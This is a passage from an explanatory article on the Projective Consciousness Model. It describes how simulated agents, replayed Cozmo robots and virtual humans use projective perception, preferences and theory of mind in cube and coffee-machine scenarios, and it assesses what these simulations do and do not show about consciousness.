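Finally, the researchers want to design experiments with people. Université Paris-Saclay advertised a doctoral project, to start in October 2025, on how projective geometry shapes people's use of affective and epistemic information when they decide whether to explore. The project combines simulated agents with behavioural experiments in virtual reality. A strong test would estimate each person's γ from how quickly things appear to shrink with distance, and ε from their errors in locating things. If the attention interpretation is right, these two numbers should predict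 how often that person switches between two objects, without being adjusted to fit the switching data.

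## Putting the model into virtual humans and robots

The curious agents have no preferences, and each encounters only objects, never other agents. Some years before building them, Rudrauf's group had given a projective inner space to agents that have preferences, plan several steps ahead and consider each other's point of view. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (*Journal of Theoretical Biology*, 2022) describes the first of these agents, whose behaviour was acted out by two toy robots. The group then put similar agents into the bodies of virtual humans.

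### Liking, disliking and apparent size

Each agent in the 2022 simulations gives every object and every other agent a preference p, from 0 for strong dislike to 1 for strong liking, with 0.5 as neutral. The effect of this preference at any moment depends on how large the thing appears in the agent's inner space. With the neutral value at 0.5, the formula for perceived value comes to

μ = 0.5 + a · s · (p − 0.5).

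Here a is an attention weight between 0 and 1, and s is the thing's apparent size, computed as the fourth root of the fraction of the field of view's volume that it fills.

Suppose a = 1 and an object the agent likes (p = 0.9) has s = 0.4 when the agent is right beside it. The object's perceived value is then 0.66. All the simulations used a distortion of γ = 0.1, so from ten units away the object's apparent size halves and its perceived value drops to 0.58. For a disliked object (p = 0.1), the value rises from 0.34 to 0.42 over the same distance. The agent therefore gains by approaching what it likes and moving away from what it dislikes.

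The group uses the fourth root of apparent volume to match an experiment on fear. In that experiment, people's reported fear of a threatening thing, such as a snake, fell roughly in inverse proportion to its distance. In the model, apparent volume shrinks as 1/(γz+1)⁴, so its fourth root shrinks as 1/(γz+1), which approaches an inverse-distance law when z is large (well beyond ten units at γ = 0.1). Moving a snake from one unit away to two would halve the fear under the inverse law, but at this γ it reduces the fourth root by only 8%. The group also assumes that the same rule governs pleasure, which the experiment did not test.

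The agent also prefers to see things well. Its uncertainty about a thing grows with distance and with the angle from its line of sight, according to a formula adapted from research on vision. To rate a situation, the agent builds a bell curve for each thing over the values from 0 to 1, centred on μ and with a width set by its uncertainty about that thing. It then measures how far each curve diverges from an ideal curve, which is narrow and lies near 1. The lower the average divergence, the better the agent rates the situation. The group calls this average "free energy", although its formula differs from Friston's.

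Geometry affects these agents mainly through apparent size. At γ = 0, the Euclidean case, an object would fill the same volume at every distance, so liking it would give the agent no reason to approach. But a programmer could give a Euclidean agent the same likes and dislikes as a projective one by multiplying each preference by 1/(γz+1), using the projective agent's γ. The uncertainty formula also depends directly on distance, so these agents would see better from close up in any geometry. The simulations varied how far ahead the agents planned, what they believed and how much they influenced each other, but not the geometry. Unlike the 2025 work, they therefore don't compare projective with Euclidean geometry.

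### Four scenes with two cubes

To choose a move, an agent works through every possible sequence of moves up to a fixed depth, finds the one with the lowest average cost, and makes the first move in that sequence. In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent is in a room with a piece of fruit, and a large box of chocolates is behind a closed door. An agent that plans one step ahead eats the fruit, because opening a door is not pleasant in itself, while one that plans two steps ahead opens the door to get to the chocolates.

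All four simulated scenes contained two agents and two cubes. Each run lasted 70 turns, and the group repeated every condition 100 times from different starting positions.

In the simplest scene, a cube the agent disliked stood between it and a cube it liked. As planning depth rose from one step to three, agents ended up closer to the liked cube and with a lower cost. At depth three, the cost first went up because the agent had to pass close to the disliked cube to get around it. The group describes this as resilience through imagination.

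The other scenes are social. To take another agent's perspective, an agent runs its own calculation from the other's position, using the preferences it thinks the other has. It learns these preferences from the other's facial expressions and orientation. If the other agent looks pleased while facing a cube, the observer raises its estimate of how much the other likes that cube. The estimate changes more when the observer sees the other agent clearly and the other directly faces the cube.

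One social scene concerned joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing with shared interest. Young children normally develop this ability in their first year, and its absence is an early sign of autism. In the scene, an agent and its companion each liked a different cube. Without theory of mind, the agent stayed with its own cube. With theory of mind, it came to like its companion's cube and went over to it, and the two looked at it together. However, the conditions differed in two ways. Agents with theory of mind could predict their companion's behaviour, and they also adopted some of its preferences. Adopting the companion's preference might have been enough to draw the agent over, so the scene does not show that perspective taking was responsible.

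In a scene modelled on social anxiety, the agent liked a cube but believed itself to be disliked by the other agent. When choosing its moves, it gave the other's imagined feelings 12.5 times the weight of its own. The nearer it came to the other, the larger it appeared in the other's imagined view and the more displeasure it expected to cause. When the other was facing elsewhere, the agent could slip past, and it reached the cube by a detour. In the most anxious condition, the agent always imagined that the other was facing it, wherever the other was really looking, and it fled and never reached the cube.

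The last scene adapts the Sally–Anne test, in which a child has to predict where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. Both agents liked the same cube, but the subject avoided that cube because it expected to meet the other agent there. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the cubes. If the other agent saw the swap, the subject still kept away from the cube they both liked. If the other agent had its back turned, the subject expected it to go to the wrong cube and went to the one they both liked.

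The differences between conditions were very large, and the group remarks that they were bound to be statistically significant. Researchers can always increase the significance of such differences in simulations by running more trials. The group also chose the settings to express existing clinical hypotheses, such as the idea that socially anxious people assume others think badly of them. The results show that these hypotheses, when written into the model, produce the behaviour they are meant to explain, but they don't show whether the hypotheses are true of patients.

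### What the robots did

The physical robots were two Cozmos, toys made by Anki with wheels, a low-resolution camera and a screen for a face. A Cozmo cannot run the model on board, so an outside computer has to control it. Olivier Belli, who wrote the simulation code, built a link that let the robots send their positions and receive their next moves. The robots determined their positions from printed markers that their cameras could recognise.

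The link worked, but the model was too slow to control the robots in real time when it planned more than two steps ahead, and all four scenes needed three. Each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences to check. With ten possible actions, there are 1,000 sequences at depth three, and the agent may also have to predict its companion's moves. The group therefore computed each run in advance and had the robots replay it. In the words of the 2022 paper, the robots were "used for illustration purposes only".

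The robots replayed behaviours from a simulation. In their 2023 review, Rudrauf and colleagues write that they generated these behaviours "in robots", which could suggest that the robots made the decisions. The replay left out most of what makes robotics difficult, because the simulated agents received each other's emotions as numbers and the positions of things as exact shapes. They did not have to recognise a smile through a poor camera or notice that a wheel had slipped. The curiosity-driven agents of the 2025 paper have not been replayed on robots, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues name robots and virtual agents as a future aim.

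### Two people, two coffee machines

The virtual humans were part of a plan to measure theory of mind in virtual reality. In *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for Immersive Psychological Research* (2023), Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues placed two of them on opposite sides of a small building at a petrol station. Both want coffee. There is a vending machine at each end of the building, and both slightly prefer the same one (0.60 against 0.55). But they strongly dislike each other (0.01), so each wants a machine to itself. They see each other briefly through sliding doors. After the doors close, each has to choose a machine without knowing where the other is going.

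The right choice depends on how each agent reasons about the other. An agent at order 0 has no theory of mind and goes to the better machine. An agent at order 1 expects the other to do just that, so it goes to the lesser machine. An agent at order 2 can consider that the other might be at order 0 or order 1. It starts with one of these assumptions and can correct it before a second trial. The subject should therefore fare as follows:

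| Subject's theory of mind | If the other agent is at order 0 | If the other agent is at order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Meets it at the better machine both times | Alone at the better machine both times |
| Order 1 | Alone at the lesser machine both times | Meets it at the lesser machine both times |
| Order 2, first assuming order 0 | Alone at the lesser machine both times | Meets it at the lesser machine, then alone at the better one |
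| Order 2, first assuming order 1 | Meets it at the better machine, then alone at the lesser one | Alone at the better machine both times |

The simulated agents behaved as expected. When a subject at order 2 ran into the other agent on the first trial, it worked out the other's order and avoided it on the second. It kept track of two predicted paths for the other agent, one for each order. Once it could tell where the other was, it adopted the order whose prediction was closer to that position.

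This inference was easy because the two orders predict opposite ends of the building, so a single sighting is enough to show which is correct. The subject also knew the other agent's preferences exactly and ran the same program, so its predictions were perfect once it had the order right.

Projective geometry also plays very little part in the task. The table follows from the preferences and the definitions of the orders, without any inner space. Rudrauf and colleagues even placed the two machines at equal distances so that distance would not affect the choice. They acknowledge that other models of recursive reasoning, which are not meant to represent consciousness, give comparable results. They see their own model as more general, because the same mechanisms of preferences and perspectives should work in any setting without a new reward function for each game. The cube and coffee-machine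 simulations do share most of their mechanisms. But the group set the preferences and the weights of social influence by hand for each scene, and the 2023 review concedes that some simulations needed ad hoc solutions.

### When preferences are unknown too

In a harder version, the subject also had to discover what the other agent felt about it. The subject disliked the other and assumed the feeling was mutual, but the other liked it (0.8) and wanted to be near it. The subject could now reason up to order 3 and the other up to order 2. The subject could estimate the other's feelings as 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8.

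Rudrauf and colleagues ran five scenarios. In three of them, the agents went to different machines, so the subject saw nothing to make it revise its beliefs. It kept thinking the other agent disliked it, and in two of them it was also wrong about the other agent's order. In one of those two, the errors cancelled out and the subject got the better machine to itself.

The agents met in the remaining two scenarios. In one, the other agent had foreseen that the subject would try to avoid it, and was waiting at the lesser machine. The subject correctly inferred order 2 and a preference of 0.8 from the other's position and happy face, and on the second trial it escaped to the better machine. In the other scenario, the subject identified the preference but could not tell order 0 from order 1, because both predicted the same behaviour. It kept its original assumption of order 1, which happened to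 be correct.

The subject therefore learned everything it needed in one scenario out of five. This is mostly a limit of the task, since no observer could do better with the same evidence. Rudrauf and colleagues suggest using such simulations to find ambiguous experiments before running them on people. That seems a good use for them, whether or not the PCM is true.

### From simulated partners to people

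The study had no human participants. The group built the scene to run in virtual reality, but the model was still too slow for many live experiments. It would also need motion capture, eye tracking and a way to read a participant's expression.

Rudrauf and colleagues reasoned that if one virtual human could correctly assess another, it could assess a real person in the same task. This would follow if people chose the way the agents do. But a participant might walk to the lesser machine because they prefer its coffee, and the virtual psychologist would conclude that the participant had first-order theory of mind.

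The group's check on preferences shows how easily this could happen. They took a subject at order 1, which expected to find the other agent at the better machine, and gradually increased its liking for that machine. When the liking was strong enough, the subject went there anyway, just as an agent at order 0 would. To measure someone's theory of mind from their choice, the experimenter would have to know how much that person likes the coffee and how much they mind company. Rudrauf and colleagues propose first observing how people behave when nothing depends on anyone else, then estimating their order of theory of mind.

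If the method works, Rudrauf and his collaborators would like to use it to assess social skills in clinical groups, including autistic children, and to train people whose professions depend on those skills.

### Smiling at someone you dislike

In the 2022 simulations, an agent's face always showed what it felt. For the 2023 review, Rudrauf and colleagues let agents choose their expressions the same way they chose their moves, by estimating what each option would lead to. In one case, an agent disliked a newcomer who was keen to meet it, but also gave weight to the newcomer's feelings. It predicted that a frown would upset the newcomer and therefore leave the agent worse off by its own measure, so it smiled.

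The virtual humans' faces also show emotion in ways the agents do not control. Negative feeling makes them turn pale and sweat, and their pupils widen. When the newcomer paid attention only to the smile, it came closer and made the first agent very uncomfortable. When it was sensitive to the involuntary signs, it moved away.

In this simulation, perspective-taking has an effect that a simple rule such as "approach what smiles" would not produce. But the group calls the results preliminary. Oddly, agents that liked the newcomer showed more pleasure than they felt, and the researchers suspect this may come from how they scaled the parameters.

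They also hope to build "perspective neural networks", in which geometrical frames shape the internal layers of a learning system. Such a system might use what it has learned by sight to recognise objects by touch. They expect these systems to be easier to understand, because a person could look into the agent's inner space and point out what it should attend to. The review describes this as work in progress and reports no results.

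### Are these agents conscious?

The 2022 paper says it is "not at all claiming" that robots or virtual humans running the PCM "are *ipso facto* conscious", and suggests that what produces experience may be a question beyond science. It claims only that the agents' behaviour could be said to be "generated according to principles that govern consciousness".

They also appeal to Igor Aleksander's list of five things an artificial system must have to include a model of consciousness: a representation of itself in the world, imagination, attention, planning and emotion. The 2022 agents have a simple version of each. Emotion, for instance, is a pair of numbers for pleasure and displeasure. But the group uses the list as a test for a *model* of consciousness, so the agents' meeting it does not show that they are conscious.

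The 2023 review comes closer to a definition. It proposes that conscious agents can be modelled as a kind of decision process in which an agent with incomplete information chooses actions while reasoning about other agents that do the same, and in which the projective group acts on the space of possible states. The proposal describes conscious agents but leaves open whether everything that fits the description is conscious.

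The group has good reason to leave that open. In the same review, they object that integrated information theory, a leading rival, would count two suitably connected light sensors as conscious. A similar objection would apply to the PCM if fitting its description were enough for consciousness. The coffee-machine agents are simple software choosing between two ends of a building, and they come close to fitting that description, although their program only approximates the formal decision process. The PCM would need a further condition to determine which systems are conscious, and the group has not proposed one.
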